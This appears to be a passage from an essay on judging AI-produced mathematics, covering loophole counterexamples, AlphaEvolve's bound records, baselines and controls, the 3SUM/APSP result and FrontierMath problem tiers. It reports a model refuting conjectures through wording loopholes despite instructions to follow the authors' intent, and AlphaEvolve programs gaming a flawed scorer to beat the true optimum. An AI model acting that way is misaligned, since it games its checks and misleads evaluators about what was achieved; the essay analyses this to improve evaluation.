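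Some of the counterexamples are so simple that the people who posed the conjectures almost certainly did not mean to include them. The trivial group, which has only one element, refuted a conjecture in number theory. A graph with a single vertex refuted another conjecture, and the model labelled it a "literal counterexample". In a geometric case, the reviewing model concluded that the answer seemed to exploit a missing hypothesis, namely that the objects be projective or proper (roughly, that they have no missing points).

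The first prompt told the model to interpret each conjecture "in the spirit that the authors intended", and the later prompts contained a similar instruction. Several answers still ended with a paragraph headed "Scope", which stated that the counterexample refuted the conjecture exactly as written and listed changes to the wording that would rule out the counterexample. In these cases the model had apparently identified the likely loophole and used it anyway.

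Some of the loopholes in the second and third passes may have arisen because the extracted summaries left out context. Conjectures often depend on assumptions from a paper's introduction, and a language model judged many of the summaries incomplete. In the first pass, however, the model had the full paper, and many of its counterexamples still seemed to depend on imprecise wording.

### What a literal refutation is worth

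Literal refutations are arguably worth taking seriously, because mathematicians publish theorems that assume a conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false as written, such a theorem is empty, since anything follows from a false assumption. An author would want to know this before others build on the statement. Firsching and colleagues call detecting flawed statements a valuable signal of reasoning, and their project sends corrections to the original sources. One correction was to Erdős Problem 978, which asks whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values not divisible by any (k − 2)th power of a prime. Attempts to write the problem in Lean showed that it needed several extra conditions, including that k is not a power of two, and the published version now contains them.

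The case against counting such a refutation as a solution is that it adds little to knowledge of the subject. A number theorist who learns that a conjecture fails for the trivial group can add the word "nontrivial" but has learned nothing about any other group. The same was true of many of the answers that Feng and colleagues collected from their 700 Erdős problems, where 50 of the 63 technically correct solutions did not address what Erdős had meant. If an evaluator counts such answers as solved problems, a model can raise its score by looking for careless wording, which is useful but is a different skill from solving the problem.

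Both arguments are right, and they are compatible if evaluators count corrections and solutions separately. A literal refutation corrects a published statement and deserves credit for that. It should count as solving an open problem only if it also answers the intended question.

### Repairing the hypothesis

To check whether a proof depends on a loophole in the formal statement, an assessor can repair the statement and see whether the result still holds. The repair should be the smallest change that excludes the loophole and that the author would plausibly accept.

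Suppose a paper conjectures that every connected graph has at least one edge. A single vertex refutes this, but the statement is true for graphs with at least two vertices, so the counterexample shows only a gap in the wording. Now suppose the conjecture is that the vertices of any triangle-free graph can be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ. A cycle of five vertices refutes this, because two colours cannot alternate all the way round an odd cycle. Requiring more than five vertices would not make the conjecture true, since a cycle of seven fails for the same reason. The five-vertex cycle is therefore a real refutation, even though it is almost as simple as the single vertex. Jenne and colleagues mention a five-vertex cycle among the suspiciously simple counterexamples they found, but its simplicity alone does not show that whoever posed the conjecture meant to exclude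 it.

The test works for proofs too. The library's statement of Erdős Problem 124 at first contained an unintended extra hypothesis that could have made the problem easier. Boris Alexeev used the system Aristotle to prove this version, but the proof did not use the extra hypothesis, so it also covered the intended statement. An assessor can often check whether a Lean proof covers the intended statement by correcting the statement and compiling the file again. The changes listed in a "Scope" paragraph are good candidates for the correction. If the old proof no longer works, the model can try to prove the corrected version.

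The test's weak point is the choice of repair. Anyone can save a conjecture by excluding each counterexample as it appears, so the new hypothesis needs some other justification, such as a definition earlier in the paper or a convention in the field. It is better still if the problem's author says what they meant. Green's problem 57 asks whether two families of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, but Green told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent could not immediately settle that version. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample based on a group with three elements, the researchers wrote the claim in Lean, and the agent proved that the two families differ.

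## How much of a numerical record is due to the model

Answering Green's question took a numerical search, several researchers and an agent that could write proofs, and the published account describes what each contributed. An improved bound is usually reported as a single number, even though people, search programs and a model may all have contributed to it. An assessor has to know how the number was produced to judge the model's share.

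### How AlphaEvolve improves a bound

Many of these numbers come from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain how they use it on mathematical problems:

1. A person writes a scoring program, which checks a proposed object and returns a number for its quality.
2. A person writes a prompt, often with advice on how to attack the problem. The process starts from a few simple programs.
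3. A language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs to make new ones.
4. The system runs and scores the new programs, and the best of them become the material for the next round.

For most bounds, the programs that the model writes are search procedures. Each has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and is scored on the quality of its final object. One call to the language model can therefore produce a program that tests millions of candidates. Much of the search is ordinary computation, guided by code that the model wrote and a scoring measure that people chose.

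The result depends heavily on how candidates are scored. The kissing number in 11 dimensions is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres and scored each arrangement by its total overlap. The search could then rank invalid arrangements by how close they were to being valid, which a pass-or-fail score would not allow. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593.

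### What happened on 67 problems

Quanta Magazine counted 23 improvements and 36 matches among the team's 67 problems, which leaves eight on which AlphaEvolve fell short. The list included solved problems, where a match is the best possible outcome, so these figures aren't a success rate on open problems. On some classical inequalities, the system guessed the optimal function within a round or two, which Georgiev and colleagues attribute to the model recognising the problem.

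AlphaEvolve's results depended heavily on advice. In one solved problem, the goal is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on never add up to more than 2 or less than −2, whatever d is. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached about 200 without help and 380 after the researchers suggested a multiplicative pattern. On difference bases (small sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number up to n), it could not beat the published value of 2.6571 by itself. The researchers then gave it code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets, and it reached 2.6390, which HorizonMath later used as a baseline. In another case, the researchers only had to tell it that a better construction existed.

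Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team, mostly working outside its own fields, needed a day or two for each. So AlphaEvolve mainly helped the team work faster and on a wider range of problems.

The model's strength sometimes mattered little. On one inequality about autocorrelations (how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself), the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a small model many times. This took about twice as many calls as the expensive model needed, and cost a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, about sets of points that contain almost all of certain lines, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions.

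The team also met what it calls a "cheating phenomenon", in which programs raised their score through a flaw in the scorer. In one example, mathematicians already know the smallest share of triangles a graph can have for a given share of possible edges. Plotted, this minimum is a curve made of upward-bulging arches. AlphaEvolve had to find the curve by choosing 100 graphs, each of which gives a point on or above it. The scorer joined the points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area underneath. But a straight line between two points on an arch passes below the arch, so AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much area as it could and scored better than the true optimum.

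Georgiev and colleagues repaired the scorer by replacing the straight lines with a proved limit on how fast the curve can rise. The system then converged to the right answer. They noticed the fault because they already knew the curve, but on an open problem the faulty score would have looked like a record.

### Measuring the size of an improvement

The simplest measure is relative improvement, the change divided by the old value. Another is the fraction of the gap closed:

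(new − old) / (opposite bound − old).

GPT-5 Pro's step-size result closed (1.5 − 1)/(1.75 − 1), or two thirds, of the gap left by version 1 of the paper. For the kissing number, the upper bound is 868, so AlphaEvolve closed 1/276 of the gap, about 0.4%.

Relative improvement depends on how the quantity is written. In 2025 AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on an exponent about sums and differences of sets from 1.14465 to 1.1584, an improvement of 1.2%. But the exponent is trivially at least 1, and the bound's excess over 1 grew by 9.5%.

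The gap fraction avoids this problem but depends on the opposite bound, which may be far from the true value. If the kissing number in 11 dimensions is 593, the one extra sphere brought the lower bound up to the true value. For the exponent, the upper bound is 4/3, and AlphaEvolve closed 7.3% of the gap. But the technique behind these lower bounds cannot exceed 1.25, and AlphaEvolve covered 13% of the distance to that limit.

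Neither measure is very informative when the score keeps rising with computing power. The second autocorrelation inequality is about how closely a certain kind of function can resemble a flat-topped block, with 1 as the upper limit. AlphaEvolve first raised the lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, so Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer and reached 0.961, which closes about 65% of the original gap to 1. But the record function is a step function with 50,000 steps, and the team believes that more steps would raise the bound again.

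Credit for a later record on the same inequality is hard to assign to one source. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) evolved a program that reached 0.9512 on its own. A person then modified the program to start from AlphaEvolve's function, and it reached 0.96258, so most of the new record comes from the old one.

### The thin-triangle record

HorizonMath's record for thin triangles is a useful example to examine in detail because Wang and colleagues print the whole program that GPT-5.4 Pro wrote. The problem is a finite version of Kakeya's needle problem, which asks how little area a needle needs to turn through every direction. There are 128 triangles, each with a vertical edge of length 1/128 on the left and tapering to a point at a horizontal distance of 1. Their slopes are fixed at 0, 1/128, 2/128 and so on, and the solver chooses how far to slide each triangle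 up or down. The triangles' areas add up to 1/2, and the aim is to overlap them so that together they cover as little area as possible.

For 128 triangles, a construction by Keich covers an area of 0.11921. AlphaEvolve reduced this by 3.7% to 0.11481, and GPT-5.4 Pro reduced it by a further 4.93% to 0.10915. The gap fraction cannot be calculated here because the theoretical lower bound contains an unspecified constant and so gives no figure for 128 triangles.

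GPT-5.4 Pro's program slides the triangles in blocks. It shifts the second half of the row, then the second half of each half, and so on down to neighbouring pairs. At first, all blocks of the same size get the same shift, so there are only seven numbers to choose. From each of five starting choices written into the program, it nudges each number up and down and keeps any change that reduces the area. It takes the best of the five results, then adjusts all 127 block shifts separately in the same way, with smaller and smaller steps.

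This is local search, a technique much older than language models. The best candidate for an insight is the use of blocks, which reduces 128 unknowns to seven in the first stage, but Keich's construction already has this form. In Georgiev and colleagues' formula for it, each triangle's position depends on the binary digits of its number, with one weight per digit. Repeatedly halving the row produces the same structure. The prompt didn't describe Keich's construction, so the model had either learned it in training or arrived at the same structure independently.

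HorizonMath's problems are supposed to resist "numerical optimization, or naive searches", yet Wang and colleagues describe this solution as a direct numerical optimization. The problem may still belong in the set if the blocks and starting points were the hard part, but Wang and colleagues don't report trying an ordinary optimiser on the 128 positions.

The baseline was also weak. AlphaEvolve had beaten Keich's construction within five to ten rounds, or one to two hours, without any hints, and Georgiev and colleagues expected longer runs with better prompts to improve the result. GPT-5.6 Sol Max has since beaten 0.11481 as well. This evidence suggests that the record came mostly from computation, which the model set up competently. Setting up the computation is still a useful ability, since GPT-5.4 Pro had at most two attempts and needed no one to design the search for it.

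### Twenty dollars of plain sampling

If a good model can write such a search in one reply, the evolutionary machinery around it may not add much. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this in February 2026 on nine problems from Google DeepMind's first AlphaEvolve report. They compared three methods, each with $20 of model calls per problem:

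- Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt again and again and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then for 20 more with three working programs from the previous batch in the prompt, along with their scores. It picks the three at random, whatever their scores, and starts afresh after ten batches.
- ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with more elaborate rules for choosing which programs to build on.

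All three methods used prompts containing very little expert knowledge. The two sampling methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ShinkaEvolve could also call two cheaper Gemini models. The table includes AlphaEvolve's own results for reference only, because its budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

| Problem (better direction) | Bound before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
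|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences (higher) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
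| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. The average ranks were 1.83 for sequential sampling, 1.89 for ShinkaEvolve and 2.28 for independent sampling. Sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve are effectively tied, particularly as Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

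On four problems, sequential sampling beat the earlier bound that AlphaEvolve's developers had set out to improve. A developer who announced those results as records in 2025 would have shown little more than that $20 of Gemini calls was enough to obtain them.

On the other five problems, sequential sampling did not reach the earlier bound. The clearest failure was the kissing number, where both sampling methods found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, although people had already found 592. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often try to write down the arrangement directly, at least in their first answer, instead of extending a known one. AlphaEvolve did something here that $20 of sampling could not, perhaps because of a larger budget, more expert advice or a better search. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because AlphaEvolve's code and costs are not public.

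Small pieces of expert knowledge also changed the results. In the circle problem, independent sampling reached only 2.632 with the minimal prompt. When the prompt included a function that calculates the largest possible radii for fixed centres, it reached 2.63598 in 1,000 programs, equal to ShinkaEvolve's best. Expert knowledge can also make results worse. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 in all three runs from a trivial starting program, but in only one of three from its developers' starting program, which places the circles in rings.

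### Changing what the search can find

All the methods in the table reached 0.3521 for the uncertainty inequality, which suggests that something other than the search limited the result. The inequality concerns a symmetric function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. If both are negative at zero, they cannot both become permanently non-negative very close to zero. The product of the two distances from zero at which they become permanently non-negative is always at least some constant C, so any example function gives an upper bound on C.

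AlphaEvolve's version of the problem allowed only functions built from four Hermite polynomials, a standard family in this area. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight and rescaled the polynomials to keep the calculation stable. With the same $20 budget, all three methods then reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the result by 0.0039, about twenty times the 0.0002 that AlphaEvolve had gained by optimising within the old one. The change had to come from people because the formulation was part of the scorer, which the search systems could not alter.

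Neither number was a record, however. Georgiev and colleagues cite a published bound of 0.32831 and an announced but unpublished one of 0.3102. The first AlphaEvolve report had therefore improved on a baseline, 0.3523, that other mathematicians had already beaten by a wide margin. When Georgiev and colleagues used the formulation behind 0.32831, which uses a different family of polynomials, AlphaEvolve reached 0.3216. The same system had reached only 0.3521 with the earlier formulation.

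### One exponent from 2007 to 2026

The exponent for sums and differences has a longer history, in which people and machines have each beaten the other's records. For two sets of whole numbers A and B, let A + B be the set of all sums and A − B the set of all differences. Suppose the size of A + B is at most a fixed multiple of the size of A. The exponent θ is the largest power for which A − B can have roughly |A + B|^θ members, however large the sets become.

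In 2007 Gyarmati, Hennecart and Ruzsa proved that any finite set U of non-negative whole numbers containing 0 gives a lower bound:

θ ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2·max U + 1).

The set U = {0, 1, 3} has six sums and seven differences, so θ is at least 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. Searching for better sets raised this bound to 1.14465. AlphaEvolve first improved it to 1.1479 with a set of 2,003 numbers, and a longer run reached 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers.

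Google DeepMind announced this on 14 May 2025, and the record was beaten the same month. Gerbicz (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, raised the bound to 1.173050 with a set of more than 10^43,546 numbers. No computer could list such a set, but formulas give the number of sums and differences. Zheng (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets*, then worked out what happens as sets of this type grow without limit. They consist of numbers whose digits are at most B and have a limited sum. The numbers are written in base 2B + 1 so that adding two of them never causes a carry. Zheng tuned the remaining parameters with a standard optimiser and found that B = 5 works best.

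| Date | Source | Lower bound | Share of the 2007 gap closed by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Gyarmati, Hennecart and Ruzsa | 1.14465 | – |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 1.1584 | 7.3% |
| May 2025 | Gerbicz | 1.173050 | 7.8% |
| June 2025 | Zheng | 1.173077 | 0.01% |
| By June 2026 | Value in *A curated collection of optimization constants* | 1.1740744 | 0.5% |

The old record had stood for 18 years, yet one person, Gerbicz, beat AlphaEvolve's within weeks by varying the 2007 construction. This suggests that the old record lasted more because the problem got little attention than because it was difficult. AlphaEvolve probably deserves some credit for Gerbicz's result, since its announcement drew attention to the problem. Public tables can misrepresent this kind of history. The database's page on the exponent, *The Gyamarti-Hennecart-Ruzsa sum-difference constant*, credits AlphaEvolve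 with 1.1479 and omits 1.1584, which makes AlphaEvolve's improvement look about a quarter of its real size.

A related exponent uses a single set A and compares how much larger A + A is than A with how much larger A − A is. The exponent cannot exceed 2. In the 67-problem study, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound to 1.1219 from a 1973 baseline of 1.0598. But Lin and Li (2026), in *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets*, point out that Penman and Wells had already reached 1.1259 in 2013. By April 2026, a system built on the open model gpt-oss-120b had raised the bound to 1.1449.

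All these searches used a scorer that needed an explicit list of the set's members, which limited how large the set could be. In July 2026 Lin and Li let their agent, Hyra, propose constructions in ordinary language, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. After about 24 hours Hyra had found a family of sets whose values approach 2, which settles the question. Lin and Li checked and corrected the argument, then used GPT-5.6 Sol to turn it into a Lean proof. The first set in the family that their theorem guarantees will beat 1.1449 has about 10¹⁹⁰ members, too many for the earlier scorer to evaluate. The agent found the construction, but only after Lin and Li had removed the need for an explicit list.

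### The controls a claim needs

To credit a record to a model, an evaluator needs to know what the same set-up would have produced without it. To find out, the evaluator keeps the score function and budget fixed and replaces one part of the set-up at a time.

| Replacement | What to conclude if it matches the record |
|---|---|
| A standard optimiser instead of the model | People's formulation and computing power are enough to explain the record |
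| Plain sampling from the same model instead of the evolutionary harness | The harness added nothing measurable |
| An older or cheaper model in the same harness | The record is no evidence of a new ability |

Standard optimisers can compete with systems that use language models. One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to fit 11 regular hexagons of side length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. According to Kravatskiy and colleagues, the best arrangement found by people needed a larger hexagon of side length 3.9434, and AlphaEvolve reduced this to 3.9301. Berthold and colleagues then got 3.9249 using general-purpose optimisation software without a language model. They still had to express the problem in a form the software could handle, so the comparison is between the model and a skilled user of older tools. Kravatskiy and colleagues' system has since reached 3.9245.

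Human edits also need a control, which is the score of the unedited program. For 23 hexagons, the program that Kravatskiy and colleagues evolved gave a side of 5.4848, worse than the 5.4286 that people had already achieved. An expert then replaced its optimisation routine and loosened some settings, and the edited program set a record of 5.4000. If they had published only the final number, readers would have credited the record to the language model.

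An older model can also do surprisingly well with a good harness. In Lin and Li's comparison for the second exponent, the system built on gpt-oss-120b reached 1.1449, while an exploratory run with the much stronger Claude Fable 5 reached 1.1133. The budgets were probably unequal, so the results can't be used to rank the models, but they show that a record can depend more on the harness than on the model.

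The missing control for the thin triangles would be easy to run. An evaluator could give a standard optimiser the exact area function and the same running time, and start it both from random positions and from Keich's. If the optimiser reached 0.109, GPT-5.4 Pro would have contributed little to the record. If it got stuck above 0.1148, the model would deserve real credit for its blocks and starting values.

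Budgets are hard to equalize. Gideoni and colleagues recommend giving every method the same expert hints and counting the cost of tuning a system's settings as part of its budget. Each method should also run several times, since a single lucky run can reverse a ranking. In their experiments, one run of ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods cost a little over $70 per problem, so expense is rarely a good reason to skip such a comparison before announcing a record.

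## Whether mathematicians count the result as an advance

Even if the thin-triangle record were entirely GPT-5.4 Pro's work, it would still be a 4.93% improvement on a quantity few people have studied. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered one exponent from 2 to 1.9992 and another from 3 to 2.9995. These reductions of 0.04% and 0.02% are much smaller, but they refuted two hypotheses that a branch of theoretical computer science had relied on for decades.

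### Why 1.9992 is different from 2

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to 0. The usual method sorts the list and then, for each number a, looks for two others that add up to −a. It does this by moving one pointer up from the smallest number and another down from the largest. Each search takes at most about n steps, so the whole method takes about n² steps.

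In the all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP), the task is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, given the length of each connection. The classical method takes each point k in turn and checks, for every pair of points, whether a route through k is shorter than the best route found so far. This takes n checks for each of n² pairs, or about n³ steps.

Researchers had sped up both methods, but only by factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. The 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve 3SUM in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above 0. The APSP hypothesis is the same claim about APSP and n^(3−ε) steps. One working value of ε is enough to refute either hypothesis, so lowering the exponent by 0.0008 refutes it as fully as lowering it by 0.5 would.

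The saving has no practical value. For a list of a million numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.011, and the new algorithm's enormous constant factors outweigh this 1% gain. The factor would reach 2 only for lists of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Ignoring constant factors, an algorithm that Baran, Demaine and Pătraşcu published in 2005 saves a factor of about 21 on a million numbers. It did not refute the hypothesis because its saving grows like (log n / log log n)², which is slower than any fixed positive power of n.

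The hypotheses mattered because of reductions, which turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. Vassilevska Williams and Williams proved in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* that APSP belongs to a group of problems where either all have algorithms faster than n³ by a fixed power of n, or none do. For years, researchers took this as evidence that every problem in the group was hard. The same reductions now give faster algorithms for all of them, including finding the second-shortest route between two points and comparing tree structures such as folded RNA.

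Some reductions run only one way. A fast test for whether any three points in a set lie on a line would give a fast 3SUM algorithm, but the reverse does not hold. The main evidence that the collinearity problem is hard is therefore gone, although there is still no better algorithm for it.

### Six shared products and one private one

All these speedups come from one matrix multiplication algorithm by Alman and Vassilevska Williams. It multiplies an N × D matrix by a D × N matrix, with D much smaller than N, when only N²/√D of the N² entries in the product are wanted. Calculating each wanted entry separately takes D multiplications, or N²√D in all. Calculating the whole product takes at least N² steps, because all N² entries must be written down. Their algorithm takes only about N²/D^0.063 steps.

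Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, show most clearly where the saving comes from. When the middle dimension D is 2, each entry normally takes two multiplications. They write each entry as the sum of six products from a shared pool, minus one product that no other entry uses. For a whole number k, a pool of 6^k products serves k·6^(k−1) entries, so an entry takes 1 + 6/k multiplications on average, or about 1.07 when k = 81. For larger D, the algorithm applies the rule repeatedly, halving D each time, and follows only the products that a wanted entry needs.

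The exponents could already be better. Alman and Vassilevska Williams left out more complicated versions with slightly larger savings, and they explain how the saving for APSP could be roughly tripled with little extra work. Karingula and Lovett accepted weaker exponents to get a simpler proof. People competing for a numerical record would not make these choices. The results were valuable because they achieved a fixed saving at all and helped explain how to get one.

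Claude found the original algorithm in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that assume a related problem is hard. The model instead developed an algorithm that breaks the assumption. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and an internal model checked the main results in Lean.

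### What experts can judge before and after

The easiest sign of importance to check in advance is how many people have tried a problem, and for how long. Many specialists had tried for decades to solve 3SUM, so a solution had to contain something they had missed. Beating a record that one person set in an afternoon is not evidence of a missed idea. When the goal is a better bound, Epoch AI counts the problem as solved once anyone beats the original record and doesn't treat later improvements as official results, because the new record will usually have received much less attention than the old one.

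The attention an open problem gets is partly a matter of convention. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton writes of such problems that "the value they have is the value we have given them". Open problems give a field long-term goals and a way to measure progress, so solving one matters even to people who will never use the answer.

Experts can also identify barriers before anyone breaks them. One such barrier was about n log n steps for multiplying two n-digit numbers. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI's October release broke it by replacing log n with log n raised to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". He expects no direct practical use from this, but argues that anyone who dwells on that misunderstands how mathematical progress eventually reaches the rest of science.

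Before a result is found, one can only guess whether a good journal would take it and how long an expert would need to find it, and often this is still true afterwards. OpenAI did not submit its October papers to journals, which Wilton lists among his complaints, so no journal referee has assessed most of them. Estimating the time reliably would require an expert to work on the problem without having seen the solution. Alman and Vassilevska Williams come unusually close to providing this evidence, because they had tried to adapt other matrix identities in a similar way before Claude's result and failed. Both had helped to develop some of the fastest known matrix multiplication algorithms, so an expert would probably have needed more than a few weeks.

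Whether a method transfers to other problems becomes clear only after the problem is solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* describes an example from spring 2026, when the model solved Erdős Problem 1196 in about 80 minutes. Tao then pointed out that its work revealed a previously undescribed link between the study of how whole numbers factorise and Markov processes, which are random processes whose next step depends only on the current state. He thought the link could matter well beyond this problem, which nobody could have known from the problem's statement.

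### Four tiers of importance

FrontierMath: Open Problems is an attempt to rate a problem's importance before anyone has solved it. Mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. Each problem gets one of four ratings. *Moderately Interesting*, a blog post about the first solution, gives the number of problems with each rating in the pilot set, which then had 15.

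| Tier | What a solution would mean | Problems in the pilot | Solved at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two independent teams have worked on a question at least ten years old, but it is no large programme's priority | 4 | 1 |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their median work were of this calibre | 5 | 0 |
| Major advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would probably learn the outline of the solution | 3 | 0 |
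| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know about it | 3 | 0 |

The set grew to 50 problems in July 2026 and lost one in September. Yang-Hui He's autumn count of ten solved problems covers this larger set. At least one AI-assisted solution was above the lowest tier. In July, David Turturean, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, solved a problem in the "solid result" tier about the 2-adic absolute Galois group. The total of ten is hard to interpret without knowing the problems' tiers, since ten moderately interesting solutions would mean much less than ten major advances.

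A perfect score is probably impossible. Based on rough guesses about each problem, Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the 49 problems (about 5) are very likely unsolvable, and hopes the share is below 40% (about 20). Even if someone correctly proved that the object a problem asks for does not exist, the verifiers could not confirm the proof.

Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem, with web search, tools for running code, and a limit of one million output tokens per run. It adds a solution to the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it.

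The editors disagree about how interesting the problems are. In the commentary that Epoch AI published with the set, Romik calls all of them interesting, while Litt writes that he does "not care for" some of them, though he defers to the specialists. Bloom expects every mathematician to find a few inclusions baffling, and says that tastes differ widely even on the board. Litt also warns that many problems, especially those that require a new record, can be judged only in retrospect, because a model might succeed just by using more computing power.

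Romik predicted that for at least the next year, any AI breakthrough would have a fairly short proof and would probably be a counterexample or a rare object. The prediction held for about three months. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples, and that one of the most important papers was 199 pages long.

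### Solved by AI, by people, or by both

Until September 2026, Epoch AI credited AI with a solution only if the system had worked completely autonomously, so it counted every collaboration as a human solution. When Huang and colleagues solved the M23 problem with AI help in August, one of them said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning, and another said that people had made some of the most important decisions. Epoch AI therefore marked the problem as solved by humans. The next day it credited AI with a 668 × 668 Hadamard matrix (a grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places), found by three people and Claude. It called this ruling provisional because the people might turn out to have supplied the core ideas.

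On 16 September Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where it believes AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It had seen several solutions in which people directed a model through many rounds but would probably not have succeeded without it. Epoch AI suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses that need a yes or no.

Of the ten solved problems that Yang-Hui He counted, five are AI solutions under the old rule, and all ten are under Epoch AI's suggested yes-or-no count. The new label describes collaborations better than the old one did, but the suggested count gives the AI full credit even for work in which people may have supplied the main idea. Reporting all three categories avoids giving the AI too little or too much credit.

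### Will Brian's hypergraph problem

The first problem solved in the set shows how a problem's rating can change. Will Brian, of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, and Paul Larson posed it in 2019. It is about hypergraphs, which are like networks except that an edge can join any number of points. The problem is to find the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point lies in at least one edge and, whichever edges are chosen, at most n points lie in exactly one of the chosen edges.

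For n = 2, three points are possible, using the edges {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Either edge alone gives a count of 2, and both together also give 2, because point 2 lies in two chosen edges and is not counted. Brian and Larson had a recursive construction for every n, which gives 3 points for n = 2, 43 for n = 15 and 60 for n = 20. They believed it was not the best possible. The task was to write an algorithm that beats their construction by a constant factor, with the improvement already holding at n = 15.

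Kevin Barreto and Liam Price were the first to get a solution, from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Geby Jaff got another shortly afterwards. Epoch AI then finished its common harness and ran six other models on the problem, four times each. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs out of 4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 1 |
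| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (max) | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 |

Models from three companies could solve the problem, while the older OpenAI and Anthropic models tested could not. That suggests a general improvement in ability rather than one lucky conversation. Epoch AI did not check whether the models in the harness could also prove the general result, as GPT-5.4 Pro had set out to do in its write-up.

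Before anyone had a solution, Brian estimated that about ten mathematicians knew the problem well, that five to ten had seriously tried it, and that an expert would need one to three months to solve it. He rated it moderately interesting, expected a solution to fit a standard specialty journal, and thought it fairly likely to lead to more mathematics. Afterwards he called the solution exciting and the problem "very interesting". He was struck by how well the lower bound now matched the upper bound, and planned to write the result up, possibly with further work based on the model's ideas. Epoch AI concluded that this matched his earlier assessment. I agree as far as a plan to publish can show, though he sounded more enthusiastic than his earlier rating.

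Brian also said he had wondered whether the model's approach might work, but that it had seemed hard to carry out. The model therefore succeeded with an idea that an expert had already considered, which is valuable but different from finding an approach nobody had thought of.

On 31 July Epoch AI removed the problem from the set because it decided in hindsight that the problem did not meet the minimum bar for notability. In March it had removed another problem with an AI-generated solution because it judged that no solution would be publishable in its own right. Epoch AI says it had rated problems cautiously because downgrading one after a success would be disappointing.

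Brian's problem was removed because it was seven years old, and the lowest tier requires a problem to be at least ten. By that definition it should never have been included, whoever solved it. The removal may still look like moving the goalposts, since Xiaolei Wu, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts, noticed colleagues in October insisting that the problems AI had solved in their fields were "actually not so important". An assessor can guard against hindsight in either direction by fixing the rating before the attempt, as Epoch AI tried to do, and keeping the original on record if the rating later changes.

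### Known techniques and new ones

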